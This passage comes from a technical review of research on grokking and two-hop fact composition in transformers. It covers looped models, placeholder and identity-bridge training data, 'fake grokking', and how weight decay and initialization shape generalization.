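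The model had trained on the original query, so it might have retrieved the memorized answer without using the replacement. Some information about Barack's wife could already have reached the position of "birth year" in earlier layers. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues also replaced the state at "birth year" with one from a query that had a different answer. The model then needed the first replacement to produce Michelle's birth year, 1964.

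Early in training, swaps from both ID and OOD facts usually failed. Swaps from ID facts began to succeed as II accuracy rose, and swaps from OOD facts did so later, as OI accuracy rose. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the alignment of states for the same entity drives generalization.

The early failures are hard to interpret, like the failed patches in Phase I, because without a working second hop even a perfect replacement would not produce 1964. Zhang and colleagues could have checked this by replacing only the state at "birth year" and keeping the original state for Barack's wife. If that also failed, the replacement for Michelle would not be the problem.

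The period between the two rises is more informative. By then, the model often answers "1964" from the state for Malia's mother, so its second hop works for Michelle's birth year. If the state for Craig's sister fails in the same query, the difference must lie in that state. Once that state starts to work as a replacement, the model has what it needs to answer "When was Craig's sister born?" This is good causal evidence that a change in the OOD-derived states makes OI generalization possible. The important change is that the second hop can use these states, and higher cosine similarity is a sign of that change.

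For II queries, the case for a causal role is weaker because the first and second hops develop at about the same time. In a causal test, *Characterizing Pattern Matching* replaced a clustered state with one for a different intermediate value, which moved the model's prediction towards the answer for that value. But the effects followed a similar pattern for inputs with weaker and stronger evidence of equivalence, even though their states clustered to different degrees. The test shows that the states affect the answer, but not that tighter clustering improves generalization. A more direct test would train a model to make states for the same entity similar and check whether II accuracy then rose earlier.

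ID cohesion is a less informative progress measure than restricted and excluded loss are in modular addition, because it covers only the first hop. A high score can mean that generalization has begun or, as in Qwen, that the model has yet to learn much of the second hop. Neither Ye and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues identifies a score that predicts when accuracy will rise.

Measuring ID cohesion also depends partly on hindsight. The training data specify which facts lead to Michelle, but Ye and colleagues chose layer 5 by patching models that had already started to generalize. Early in memorization, the handover between hops happens in a different layer, so low cohesion at layer 5 in Phase I could partly reflect measuring in the wrong layer.

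## Experiments in which models learn to combine two facts never used in composition

By Phase III, a standard model can answer "When was Craig's sister born?" but not "What is the home town of Craig's sister?" Its upper layers, which carry out the second hop, have no copy of the fact that Craig's sister, Michelle, has Chicago as her home town. Longer training doesn't help, because storing that fact there would not improve the model's answer to any training question.

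Researchers have found two ways past this point. One is to run the same layers twice, so the second hop can use the facts in the lower layers. The other is to keep the standard model and change how the atomic facts are presented during training. Either way, OO accuracy rises only after a long delay.

### Sharing weights between the two hops

In 2024, Wang and colleagues gave the upper four layers of their 8-layer model the same weights as the lower four and trained it in the standard world at φ = 12.6. Researchers call such a model looped because it applies the same stack of layers twice. Once the model has learned Michelle's home town as an atomic fact, the layers that carry out the second hop also contain that fact. Accuracy on OO queries, which had stayed at zero in the standard runs, rose, but much more slowly than on II queries.

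Looping has an advantage under efficiency theory's fact count. A looped model needs only one copy of each fact, so its two-step circuit stores 40,000 facts instead of up to 78,000. Memorizing at φ = 12.6 requires storing 518,800 facts, about 13 times as many as the looped circuit. But the looped circuit stores ID and OOD facts in the same place, so judging by the fact count alone, the model should learn OO queries along with II queries, and the delay between them must have another cause.

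### Three stages in a looped model

Kohli and colleagues studied the delay more closely in the standard world at φ = 7.2. They trained a stack of four layers with 1, 2, 4 or 8 loops, keeping the number of parameters the same. One loop gives an ordinary 4-layer transformer, and two loops give the 2024 design. OO accuracy never rose with one loop, but it did with two, and it rose sooner with more loops.

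Training with four loops had three stages. The model first fitted its training data without generalizing. II accuracy then rose to near perfect, and OO accuracy rose only after that.

Kohli and colleagues' timings for the four-loop model don't quite agree. They place overfitting at around 100 epochs and OO success at around 10,000, but they also report that OO accuracy converges after about 2,000 epochs with four loops and 7,000 with two. The 10,000 is probably a rough order of magnitude. If 2,000 is right, the four-loop model took about 20 times as long to learn OO queries as to fit its training data, rather than the 100 times implied by the 10,000 figure.

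Converting epochs to steps allows a comparison with other runs at φ = 7.2:

| Run | Point in training | Epochs (approx.) | Steps (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli and colleagues, four loops | Training data fitted | 100 | 61,000 |
| Kohli and colleagues, four loops | OO accuracy converges | 2,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Kohli and colleagues, two loops | OO accuracy converges | 7,000 | 4,300,000 |
| Wang and colleagues, standard | Training ends, OO accuracy zero | 3,270 | 2,000,000 |
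| Zhang and colleagues, standard | Training ends, OO accuracy near chance | 45,700 | 3,500,000 |

The 2024 standard run ended before even a two-loop model would have converged, so on its own it is weak evidence that standard models never learn OO queries. The later standard run is much stronger evidence because it lasted more than six times as many epochs as the two-loop model needed to converge.

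Weight decay alone can't explain the timing. The two-loop and four-loop models had the same number of weights and the same weight decay of 0.01, yet the two-loop model took 3.5 times as many steps. Each step takes more computation with four loops, but the four-loop model still needed fewer hours.

### What the logit lens shows at each stage

Kohli and colleagues applied the logit lens to the two-loop model and to an 8-layer standard model, which does the same amount of computation with separate weights in every layer. At each depth, they checked whether they could read the bridge entity at the first relation and the answer at the second.

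In the first stage, the looped model answered training queries correctly, but the bridge was not reliably readable, which suggests memorization. In the second, the bridge became readable, and the correct answers to II queries appeared at greater depth. In the third, the model also answered OO queries correctly. The standard model went through only the first two stages. It could recover Michelle from a question about Craig's sister but could not complete the second hop.

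Based on a patching experiment, Kohli and colleagues suggest that the standard model might also fail because the bridge appears too late, leaving too few layers for the second hop. The bridge became readable around layer 5 for II queries but only from layer 7 for OO queries. This can't be the general explanation, because Wang and colleagues found the correct bridge at layer 5 for OO queries too, and a late bridge would also prevent success on OI queries, which standard models eventually learn to answer. Perhaps the standard model in the patching experiment had not yet reached Phase III.

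### The bridge has to arrive in a usable form

A looped model learns Michelle's home town from an atomic query that contains the token "Michelle". In a two-hop query, the second pass gets a hidden state instead of that token. The same weights can look up her home town only if that state is similar enough to the one the token would have produced.

Zhang and colleagues measured this resemblance in a looped model of their own, which applies the same four layers twice. They compared the layer-5 state for a bridge entity with the layer-1 state at that entity's own token in an atomic query. The average cosine similarity was 0.81 in the looped model and about zero in a standard one.

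The looped model correctly answered 100% of II queries, 97% of OI and IO queries, and 84% of OO queries. The paper's appendix gives lower figures for a shared-weight model, 80% on OI and 60% on OO, without explaining the difference. A model with two layers used twice reached only about 10% on OO queries, and deeper models did better.

If an OOD fact in either position independently lowered accuracy by three percentage points, OO accuracy would be about 94%, but it is 84%. One possible reason for the larger drop is that a slightly unusual state for Craig's sister works for second hops that the model was trained on from many other states, but not for a fact it was trained on only in isolation.

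Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoLoop*, tested whether the form of the bridge state holds looped models back. Their dataset has two separate sets of 500 entities, and the composed facts in training use only one set. After 3,000 epochs, a two-loop model correctly answered 71.1% of new queries about that set but only 8.3% of those about the other. Yet for both sets, the first pass gave the correct bridge entity a probability of almost 1.

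The bridge states had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the entities' token embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens at the input. On a similar measure, Zhang and colleagues found 0.68 in their looped model and 0.35 in their standard one. Fu and colleagues then mixed each bridge state with the embedding of its most probable token, without further training. A 10% share of the embedding raised accuracy on the second set from 8.3% to 25.9%, and a share of about half brought accuracy on both sets close to 100%. The model had therefore already learned the facts and could combine them once the bridge state was more like a token embedding.

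OO accuracy may therefore rise in the third stage because the bridge states come to resemble the inputs that the second pass can use. But Zhang and colleagues measured this resemblance only in trained models, so they don't show that it increases at the same time as OO accuracy.

Looping does not guarantee that a model learns to combine two facts never used in composition. Zhang and Chen trained two-loop models on facts with the same kind of split. With two composed facts per ID atomic fact, the models answered at most a quarter of II queries correctly by the end of training. With four, models trained only on answers got all II queries right, but OO accuracy never exceeded 7.2%.

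These models may have failed where the earlier ones succeeded for several reasons. They had fewer composed facts per atomic fact, and training stopped at 3,000 epochs, less than half the number the two-loop model of Kohli and colleagues needed. The test was also stricter than in the standard world because the OOD entities never serve as bridges in training, so nothing directly pushes their states into a usable form.

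### Memorized answers in the first pass

Looping also let Fu and colleagues see what their model could answer halfway through its computation, by reading its predictions after one pass. Early in training, these were correct for the composed training facts, so a single pass was enough to retrieve the memorized answers. First-pass accuracy later fell as test accuracy rose, ending at 8.8%, even though the predictions after the second pass were all correct.

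This is more direct evidence of a change in method than the causal strengths in the 2024 experiment. But it shows only that the output layer can't decode the memorized answers after one pass, so they may still be in the weights.

The change doesn't always occur. Zhang and Chen found a similar fall in first-pass accuracy in models that used learned vectors to mark token positions. When they used rotary position embeddings instead, which are also common, first-pass accuracy stayed at 99% and II accuracy fell from 78% to 13%. Those models kept answering training queries in one pass and rarely learned to compose.

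### Showing facts in the second-hop position

Venuto and Venuto found that a model can succeed on OO without looping. Their main experiments used a standard 8-layer model and a 200-entity world with 4,000 atomic facts, 95% of them ID. At φ = 12.6, the training data also includes about 47,900 composed facts, all built from ID facts.

They kept these data and added a second version of every atomic fact, with a placeholder token in front:

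(placeholder, Michelle, home town) → Chicago

This puts "Michelle" in the second position, where the model forms the state for the bridge entity, and "home town" in the third, where the second relation of a two-hop query appears. The new examples contain no compositions, whereas He and colleagues trained on composed queries that included OOD facts.

With the added examples, OO accuracy no longer stayed near zero but rose after a delay and eventually reached 100%. Venuto and Venuto then changed one part of the training data at a time:

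- **Only OOD facts in the new format.** The model failed on OO queries, so seeing Michelle's home town in the right position was not enough.
- **All ID facts but only some OOD facts in the new format.** OO accuracy rose only part of the way.
- **No composed facts.** The model failed on both II and OO queries.

Venuto and Venuto suggest that the ID facts connect the new format to composition. An ID fact appears both after the placeholder and as the second hop of composed queries, so the model may learn to handle both cases alike. OOD facts in the same format could then use the same second-hop computation. In Phase III, ID atomic facts seem to similarly connect the names of bridge entities to the states used for composition.

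This is only a hypothesis, because Venuto and Venuto did not examine the model's hidden states. The placeholder examples enter at the bottom of the network like any others, so the model could answer them in its lower layers without adding anything to the upper ones. Patching the state at "Michelle" from a placeholder query into a two-hop query would test whether the two formats share a second hop. It would also help to know which OO queries succeeded in the second ablation. If they were the ones whose second fact had appeared after the placeholder, each fact would need to appear there itself.

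At full scale, OO accuracy in the standard world rose later and had not reached 100% when training ended. It did not rise when the new format left out the ID facts, or when it included only some of the OOD facts. Venuto and Venuto trained both sizes for the same number of steps, so if φ was the same, the model made about a tenth as many passes through the larger dataset. With partial exposure, OO accuracy might therefore have risen with more training. They did not repeat the third ablation at this scale.

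In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) found another way to get OO answers by changing only the data. They trained the model to map each bridge entity to itself, and they attribute the method's success to a shortcut from the first entity to the answer rather than to two lookups. When Venuto and Venuto adapted the method to their own world without composed facts, II and OO accuracy both stayed at zero.

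### Adding the missing facts directly

Zhang and colleagues tested more directly whether missing upper-layer copies cause the failure. After a standard model had finished its 3.5 million training steps, they trained its layers 6 to 8 on the OOD atomic facts. These layers received layer-5 states, rather than tokens, for the entity and the relation. The states came from composed training queries. The researchers alternated this with ordinary training to preserve what the model had already learned.

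Accuracy on IO and OO queries improved substantially within 7,750 steps, which took less than an hour. This is good evidence that the rest of the circuit was already in place and that the upper layers lacked only the OOD facts.

The form of the input also mattered. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues fed ordinary token embeddings for all atomic facts into the fifth layer throughout training. IO accuracy reached nearly 100%, but OO accuracy reached only about 4%, and OI accuracy was about 6%, compared with over 80% after standard training. The upper layers had learned the facts, but the extra training apparently interfered with the alignment that OOD first hops depend on.

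### How this phase differs from Phase III

Ye and colleagues found that standard models can learn to answer OI queries. This only requires the state for Craig's sister to become usable by second hops that already work. An OO query also requires a usable second hop for an OOD fact, so the model should learn OI queries no later than OO queries.

Kohli and colleagues tested only II and OO queries, so they may have missed an OI phase between their second and third stages. Part of the long delay could come from aligning OOD first hops, as in a standard model. Tracking IO queries, whose first hop is an ID fact, would help separate the causes. If IO accuracy rose together with II accuracy in a looped model, the remaining delay would come from the first hop. If it rose much later, the model would also be slow to reuse atomic facts in the second hop.

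OO success can also be temporary. Zhang and Chen built a looped model that passes the bridge entity to the second pass as a token embedding. When they trained it to predict only the answers, OO accuracy rose to about 99% and stayed there. When they trained it to predict every token, OO accuracy peaked at an average of 78% over six runs and then fell to 49%, although the model still recalled both facts. II accuracy remained near 100%. The compositions in the training data keep the second hop in use for ID entities, but no training example requires it to keep working for OOD ones.

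### Architecture or data?

Venuto and Venuto show that, at least in a small world, a standard 8-layer transformer can represent a solution to the OO case and ordinary training can find it. The obstacle is the combination of separate weights in each layer and training data that contain OOD facts only on their own. Looping removes the need for a second copy of each fact, while the placeholder examples apparently lead the model to store one.

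A looped model still needs composed ID facts to learn how to use the output of one lookup as the input to another. But looping, unlike the placeholder method, does not require knowing in advance where a fact will be needed. The placeholder method worked fully only when the researchers rewrote every atomic fact for the position of the second hop. In a three-hop query, an OOD fact could be needed in the second or third position, and nobody has tested whether one extra format would be enough.

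## A 2026 challenge: whether grokking replaces one circuit with another

In 2024, Wang and colleagues explained grokking as the gradual replacement of a memorizing circuit by a more efficient two-step circuit. This had become the standard account by 2026. Pan and colleagues repeat it in their survey and attribute the replacement to optimization bias and weight decay. They present it as a 2024 finding, although it was an interpretation of that year's findings. They also say the ability to compose appears suddenly, although the causal strengths in the 2024 model changed smoothly.

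In January 2026, He and colleagues argued instead that the two-step path forms early in training for ID facts and that a model follows the same path before and after grokking. In their account, grokking then brings more memorized facts into that path. Their July version calls the path "easy-acquire". If they are right, a model with suitable training examples can skip most of the wait for grokking.

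### Three stages on OO queries

He and colleagues trained a looped model in the standard world at φ = 18 and followed its performance on OO queries, such as "What is the home town of Craig's sister?" With the logit lens, they checked how often the correct bridge, here Michelle, was found. The model went through three stages:

1. By about step 100,000, it had fitted its training data.
2. Over the next 200,000 steps, Michelle became consistently readable in its intermediate layers.
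3. It then learned to get from Michelle to Chicago, and its accuracy stabilized after 1 million steps.

By the end of the first stage, the model can already recall that Craig's sister is Michelle, but the bridge takes another 200,000 steps to appear. The model can answer an atomic query even if it retrieves "Michelle" only at the last layer, but for a two-hop query it has to retrieve her name early enough to leave layers for a second lookup. The second stage probably moves the first lookup to earlier layers.

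The third stage is the longest, at roughly 700,000 steps. Throughout it, the model can identify Craig's sister but can't yet reliably use that answer to find her home town.

### Adding composed examples of OOD facts

To test whether this wait is necessary, He and colleagues added composed training examples that each combine an OOD fact with an ID fact. For the OOD fact about Craig's sister, the added example might be "When was Craig's sister born?" For the OOD fact about Michelle's home town, it might be "What is the home town of Barack's wife?" They never added the OO test queries.

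With examples of both kinds, the model learned the same path within 300,000 steps, and the bridge was readable every time it answered an OO query correctly. He and colleagues conclude that this model and the one that grokked naturally reached the same solution. They see grokking as a slow substitute for composed examples missing from the training data.

However, the added examples also change what the test measures. Once Craig's sister and Michelle's home town have both appeared in composed training facts, they are no longer OOD facts, and the question that combines them is in effect a held-out II query. The table classifies the same test query by whether each fact has had practice in its position:

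| Added examples | Practice as first hop | Practice as second hop | Test query is in effect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | OO | Bridge readable by about 300,000 steps, accuracy stable after 1 million |
| Both positions | Yes | Yes | II | Correct answers with a readable bridge within 300,000 steps |
| Second hop only | No | Yes | OI | Delayed rise in accuracy without a readable bridge |
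| First hop only | Yes | No | IO | Plotted, but not discussed in the main text |

Every account of fact composition predicts that a model will learn II queries before OO queries, so the faster run doesn't show that the wait was unnecessary for the original task, in which the OOD facts appear only on their own.

It does show that very little practice may be enough. About 63% of the OOD facts occur as first hops in OO queries, and about 63% as second hops. If He and colleagues added one example per fact and position, as their description suggests, they added only about 2,500 examples to 684,000 composed facts. By comparison, an ID fact at φ = 18 appears about 18 times in each position. So few examples would probably not teach a model to compose from scratch, which supports the idea that the OOD facts used a path the model had already learned from other examples.

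The bridge was readable by about step 300,000 in both runs, but only the model with added examples could answer the queries by then. This timing suggests that the examples mainly shortened the third stage, in which the model learns to use the bridge.

It is less clear that the faster model counts as "non-grokked". If it also fitted its training data by about step 100,000, it took up to three times as long to generalize as to fit the data. He and colleagues recommend stopping at training saturation when there are enough composed examples, but the 300,000-step figure doesn't show that the model could already generalize at saturation.

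### Fake grokking

Adding examples for the second hop alone raised accuracy on OO queries long after saturation, as in ordinary grokking, but the correct answers did not come with a readable bridge. He and colleagues call this "fake grokking" and conclude that delayed generalization and the two-step path can occur separately.

The delay is easy to explain because the test query resembles an OI query, a type that Ye and colleagues found standard models learn late. Training now uses Michelle's home town as a second hop, but Craig's sister appears only in an atomic fact.

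The missing bridge is harder to explain. The facts are random and no training example links Craig's sister to Chicago, so to answer correctly, the model has to use both the fact that Craig's sister is Michelle and the fact that Michelle's home town is Chicago. Memorized answers to other queries can't replace either fact. Some information that distinguishes Michelle from other entities must therefore reach the second lookup, even if the logit lens can't decode it as her name. Other two-hop models have used intermediate states that the logit lens could not decode, so "fake" may be too strong a word for what this model does.

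He and colleagues also base the label on the model's later failure to compose new facts with old ones. This is better evidence of a real difference, because it concerns what the model can do. The failure would fit a model that represents bridge entities in a format used only for composition. When such a model learns a new fact, it might learn to output the name "Michelle" without producing the internal state that its second hop needs.

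That doesn't explain why the bridge became readable with examples for both positions but not with examples for the second hop alone. Patching the state for Craig's sister into another query would show whether the model passes Michelle along in an unreadable form. He et al. report no such test and acknowledge that they lacked the computing power to explore which kinds of training data cause fake grokking.

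### Learning 2,000 new facts

A model that has learned composition as a general rule should be able to apply it to any fact it learns later. To test this, He and colleagues trained their finished models further on 2,000 new atomic facts, each pairing a familiar entity with a familiar relation that the entity had not had before. The data also included 8,000 of the original ID facts and all of the about 32,000 composed facts that these could form. None of the composed examples used a new fact.

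Suppose the new facts include (Craig, teacher) → Michelle and (Michelle, favourite city) → Paris. The naturally grokked model could often use a new fact immediately as the first hop. Asked when Craig's teacher was born, it recovered Michelle and then 1964. But asked for the favourite city of Barack's wife, it recovered Michelle and failed to reach Paris, although it had learned the new fact about her. The model trained on composed examples for both positions performed like the naturally grokked one. The "fake grokked" model memorized the new facts but could not use them even as first hops.

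New facts thus behave like the OOD facts in a standard model, which can serve as first hops but not as second hops. The main difference is that a standard model has to train for a long time before OOD facts work as first hops. A grokked model already has a usable state for Michelle, and a new fact that leads to her apparently produces that state straight away.

The failure in the second hop is more surprising in a looped model, which should need only one copy of each fact. But the failure may not be permanent. He et al. plot 40,000 steps of this further training, while the same kind of model needed hundreds of thousands of steps to use OOD facts as second hops the first time. Zhang et al. trained their looped model, which did learn IO queries, for about 1.2 million steps. He et al. expect the new facts to become usable after another grokking phase or with many more examples.

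These results fit the integration account well. Even after the path exists, each fact has to become available to its second hop, which takes either practice or time. The results also indicate that the model has not learned a general rule for composing facts, since such a rule would not require integrating each fact separately.

### Does the experiment test replacement?

The 2024 explanation concerns whether a model answering II queries stops relying on the answers it memorized for many similar queries during training. An OO query has no memorized answer, because its facts never appear in a composed example. The slow stage that He and colleagues observed can therefore show how a model extends a two-step path, but not whether that path earlier replaced memorized answers.

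He and colleagues chose a high φ because efficiency theory predicts that it speeds up the change of circuit, but this choice also makes the earlier change hard to see. At φ = 18, the standard model of 2024 learned II queries before it had finished fitting its training data, and a looped model would probably also learn them early. The path could then seem to have formed naturally even if the large supply of composed examples had only shortened the competition between circuits.

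Their training curves track accuracy on the training data and on OO queries, and how often the bridge was found, but they don't include II accuracy either. The claim that the path for ID facts is the same before and after grokking rests largely on comparing finished models, one of which had extra examples. A direct comparison would trace the same II queries through one model at saturation and again after grokking.

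Even identical traces would not prove that the computation was the same. Ye and colleagues found that a bridge can be readable before the model uses it, so a model could meet the "bridge found" criterion and appear to follow the two-step path while retrieving a memorized answer.

He et al. limit their conclusions to models with shared weights and say that standard transformers seem unable to compose OOD facts even after extensive training. Venuto and Venuto have since shown, with their placeholder examples, that they can. This makes the integration account more widely applicable, because it suggests that a standard model can also bring new facts into a path it learned from other facts.

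### Where the two accounts conflict

The integration and replacement accounts could both be true of the same model, which would resolve much of the disagreement. The integration account describes which facts the two-step path can use, and the replacement account describes what happens to the answers that the model memorized before it had that path. As each fact becomes available to the second hop, the model could answer more queries in two steps and rely less on memorized answers to the training queries that use that fact.

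Integration could even describe part of the rise in II accuracy if, as Ye and colleagues' results suggest, the facts practiced most as second hops join the path first. The 2024 causal strengths can't rule this out because they are averages over 300 queries.

The accounts do conflict over what a model does when it first fits its training data. If the path already exists for ID facts in general, the model should answer most new II queries, and its answers to training queries should depend on the bridge. Neither was true at lower values of φ, in the 2024 models or in Zhang and colleagues' replication. Kohli and colleagues also saw memorization come first in a looped model, so shared weights alone don't produce an early path. The description by He and colleagues may hold for data with very many composed facts, but it isn't a general account of how models learn II queries.

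The remaining question is whether memorized answers disappear. Zhang and colleagues offer some evidence from an experiment that blocked attention, which lets one position use information from another. In two-hop queries, they stopped the last position ("birth year") from using information from the first relation ("wife") in three consecutive layers at a time. Blocking the lower layers made almost no difference, while blocking layers 6 to 8 reduced accuracy to nearly zero.

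A memorizing circuit that combined all three tokens in the lower layers should have kept working under the second block. It didn't produce correct answers, which suggests that the trained model no longer depends on such a circuit. The circuit may still exist, though, because the blocked two-step circuit may have produced wrong logits that outweighed the memorized answers. Zhang and colleagues also don't say whether the queries came from the training set, whose answers the model could have memorized.

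Repeating this blocking experiment throughout training could show whether grokking replaces the memorizing circuit or adds a second one. During memorization, a model should still answer many training queries with layers 6 to 8 blocked. If it lost that ability as II accuracy rose, the memorizing circuit would be losing its influence. If it kept the ability, the memorizing circuit would still be working alongside the new one.

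## Changing weight decay and initial weights: tests of the efficiency explanation

According to efficiency theory, training favours the circuit that produces the largest logits for a given parameter norm. Changing the pressure on the norm should therefore change what a model learns. The 2024 fact-composition runs tested this only by strengthening weight decay, which made II accuracy rise sooner. Other researchers have varied the size of the initial weights or removed weight decay. Most of this work uses arithmetic, but the identity-bridge experiments use stored facts.

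### Small initial weights favour rules in arithmetic

In *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to apply two operations in turn to a number x between 20 and 99. Each operation was adding 5, adding 1, subtracting 2 or subtracting 8, which gives 16 ordered pairs. For "subtract 2, then subtract 8", the training data deliberately gave the wrong answer, x − 6 instead of x − 10. The reverse pair, "subtract 8, then subtract 2", was left out of training and used as the test. A model that has learned the separate operations should answer x − 10, while one that treats the two orders as the same pair should repeat the exception, x − 6.

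Models with small initial weights tended to answer x − 10, while those with larger initial weights tended to answer x − 6. Deep models with very large initial weights failed even on familiar pairs when the numbers were new. Zhang, Lin and colleagues explain these results by how much a model must learn in each case: four operations for x − 10, ten pairs for x − 6 if order is ignored, and every training example separately for the models that failed. The argument resembles the one based on counting stored facts in the 2024 fact-composition work.

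A follow-up by the same group, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, removed the wrong answers and held out both orders of the pair. Each weight started as a random number with mean zero and standard deviation d^(−γ), where d is the number of inputs to the layer, so a larger γ means smaller weights. With weight decay at 0.01, three values of γ gave three different outcomes. The second column gives the standard deviation for a layer with 768 inputs, the width of the standard fact-composition models:

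| γ | Initial standard deviation | New numbers, familiar pairs | New pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.26 | Poor | Poor |
| 0.5 | 0.036 | Good | Poor |
| 0.8 | 0.005 | Good | Good |

GPT-2's usual standard deviation of 0.02 corresponds to a γ of about 0.59 at this width.

Weight decay can't explain the differences in this table. Training lasted about 92,000 steps, with a learning rate that peaked at about 0.00015 and then fell. At a weight decay of 0.01, an unused weight would shrink by only about 7% over the whole run. By comparison, raising γ from 0.2 to 0.8 makes the initial weights about 54 times smaller. The initial weights must therefore affect which solution the model finds, not which of two established circuits weight decay removes. In efficiency theory, this concerns how quickly the circuits develop, and small initial weights may take away the memorizing circuit's head start.

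Stronger weight decay did have an effect of its own. In a three-layer model with γ = 0.5, the 2024 paper varied weight decay from 0.003 to 0.3 and the peak learning rate from 0.00005 to 0.0006, with nine runs per setting. Raising either made correct answers to the held-out pair more common. But the two are not independent, because AdamW shrinks each weight in proportion to the learning rate multiplied by the weight decay, so the strongest combination shrinks weights 1,200 times as fast as the weakest.

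### What these experiments measure

To compare the solutions, Zhang, Lin and colleagues measured the stable rank of a weight matrix in the first layer. A matrix can be split into separate patterns, and its singular values are their strengths. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. It is 4 for four patterns of equal strength, but only 1.03 if one pattern has strength 10 and the other three have strength 1. The models that generalized to new pairs had the lowest stable rank.

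This is consistent with the idea that they found a simpler solution, but stable rank doesn't measure efficiency, because doubling every weight in a matrix quadruples its squared norm without changing its stable rank.

The 2025 paper also found something similar to the clustering of bridge entities. When the researchers hid the second operation from the model, inputs with the same intermediate result, such as 25 + 1 and 21 + 5, produced similar outputs in the models that generalized to new pairs, but not in those that handled only familiar pairs.

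As a further test, the researchers gave some pairs answers that broke the rule and measured how long the models took to fit the data. Each added exception slowed training when the initial weights were small, but the number of exceptions made little difference when they were large. When the exceptions were "add 5, then add 1" and "add 1, then add 5", the model was also slow to learn "add 5 twice" and "add 1 twice", although those answers followed the rule. This is good evidence that the model used the same representation of an operation in different pairs.

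The task is easier in two ways than composing facts. First, each operation in the held-out pair appears in both positions during training, so the test is closer to an II query than to an OO query, although the papers call it out-of-distribution. Second, the order of additions and subtractions doesn't affect the result. Attention patterns in the 2024 paper suggest that the model combined the number with each operation separately and then merged the two results. A model can't find the birth year of Barack's wife this way, because it has to identify her as Michelle before it can look up the year.

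Small initial weights and strong weight decay also helped on more language-like tasks. On COGS, a test of interpreting sentences with new structures, models with both settings and models with neither exceeded 99% accuracy on familiar structures after 20,000 training examples, but the models with both were clearly better on new structures. These comparisons changed both settings at once, so they don't show how much each contributed.

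### The identity bridge

Lin, Chen and Xu tested the effect of regularization on stored facts. Their training data contained atomic facts and identity bridges (examples such as Michelle → Michelle), but no composed facts. Models trained without the identity bridges failed on two-hop queries, while models trained with them did well on the simplest version of the task, in which each first entity leads to one bridge entity and each bridge entity to one answer.

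To explain this, Lin and colleagues analysed a simplified model without trainable attention. Each token adds the same scores to the possible answers whatever the other tokens are, so the logits for the query about Barack's wife are the sum of the scores from "Barack", "wife" and "birth year".

Once such a model fits its data, cross-entropy loss keeps pushing the logits up. Under standard assumptions, the weights tend towards a solution that separates each correct answer from every wrong one by a fixed margin with the smallest possible parameter norm. This is close to the criterion in efficiency theory, but it comes from the loss, without weight decay.

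The table of scores is the product of two weight matrices. For such a product, the smallest parameter norm corresponds to the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. A small nuclear norm favours tables in which different tokens reuse the same pattern of scores. With a very large number of entities, the following scores meet every condition in the paper, and their nuclear norm is within 0.2% of the minimum:

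| Token | Score for Michelle | Score for 1964 | Score for any other bridge entity | Score for any other answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barack | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| wife | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Michelle | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| birth year | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Adding the rows gives the right answer to all three kinds of training example, each time by a margin of exactly 1. For Barack's wife, Michelle gets 1.25 and no other candidate gets more than 0.25. For Michelle's birth year, 1964 gets 2 and the next-highest candidates get 1. For "Michelle" alone, Michelle gets 2 and 1964 gets 1.

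For the two-hop query, 1964 gets 0.5 − 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, Michelle gets 0.25, and every other answer gets 0.75. The model answers correctly, although no training example combined the two facts.

The 0.5 that "Barack" adds to 1964 is crucial, though no training example requires it. It lowers the nuclear norm by making Barack's scores exactly half of Michelle's, so that one pattern can serve both. The singular values for this part of the table then add up to 2.5, compared with 2.83 if "Barack" added nothing to 1964. At the exact minimum, "Barack" adds about 0.54. Without the identity examples, the solution with the lowest nuclear norm gives "Barack" no positive score for 1964, and the model answers "Michelle".

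The proof covers only the simplest task, and only when the number of entities is sufficiently large. It also assumes that training reaches the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, which the theory of gradient descent doesn't guarantee. Lin and colleagues justify this assumption by showing that the scores in trained models closely match the predicted ones.

### The cheapest solution can be a shortcut

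In a solution like this, the model links Barack directly to 1964 without looking up Michelle. A preference for efficient solutions therefore doesn't always favour a two-step circuit, since a direct link may be even more efficient.

The shortcut fails when Barack leads to several bridge entities. The scores for "Barack" must then cover the birth years of his wife, his mother and every other bridge entity. The scores for "wife" can't pick out the right year, because they are the same whoever the first entity is. If there are C possible answers, a model that relies on this shortcut should be right about one time in C. Lin and colleagues found that the accuracy of both the simplified model and a standard GPT-2 fell as C increased.

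This may explain why Venuto and Venuto got no correct two-hop answers when they adapted the method to their own world without composed facts. Every entity in that world has all 20 relations, so a model that used only the first entity and the second relation would have up to 20 candidates. The shortcut would give about 5% accuracy at best.

The shortcut also depends on each entity having only one role. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, first entities, bridge entities and answers come from three separate sets, so Barack has no birth year of his own. In the standard world, an entity can play any of these roles, so a direct link from Barack to Michelle's birth year could interfere with answering when Barack was born.

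The simplified model failed on three-hop queries when trained only on atomic facts and identity examples. It succeeded when training also included two-hop examples, which strengthened the links between entities two steps apart.

Commercial-scale training may produce similar shortcuts. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained language models on single facts, then gave them prompts that left out the middle relation, such as asking in which city a novel "was born". For questions the models had learned to answer correctly, the probability of the novelist's birthplace rose even with these prompts. Adding identity examples to the fine-tuning did not significantly improve performance, perhaps because models that can already repeat a name have learned something equivalent.

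### Regularization brings the states together

As C increased, small initial weights made accuracy fall more slowly and kept it above 1/C. This is evidence that the model was no longer relying only on the shortcut, because exceeding 1/C requires information about which relation follows "Barack". Stronger weight decay also restored much of the lost accuracy.

Both changes brought the hidden state for "Barack's wife" closer to the state for the token "Michelle". The second hop can then use what the model learned from atomic facts about Michelle. In a run with small initial weights and C = 2, the direct links from first entities to possible answers formed before the model could answer two-hop queries reliably. Accuracy then rose as the states aligned.

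This links regularization to the clustering that Ye and colleagues measured with cosine scores, and makes it more plausible that a preference for small weights helps OOD-derived states join the clusters. But the evidence for alignment is thin. It consists mainly of two-dimensional maps of six examples per setting, and such maps can distort distances. Regularization might also improve alignment and accuracy through separate mechanisms.

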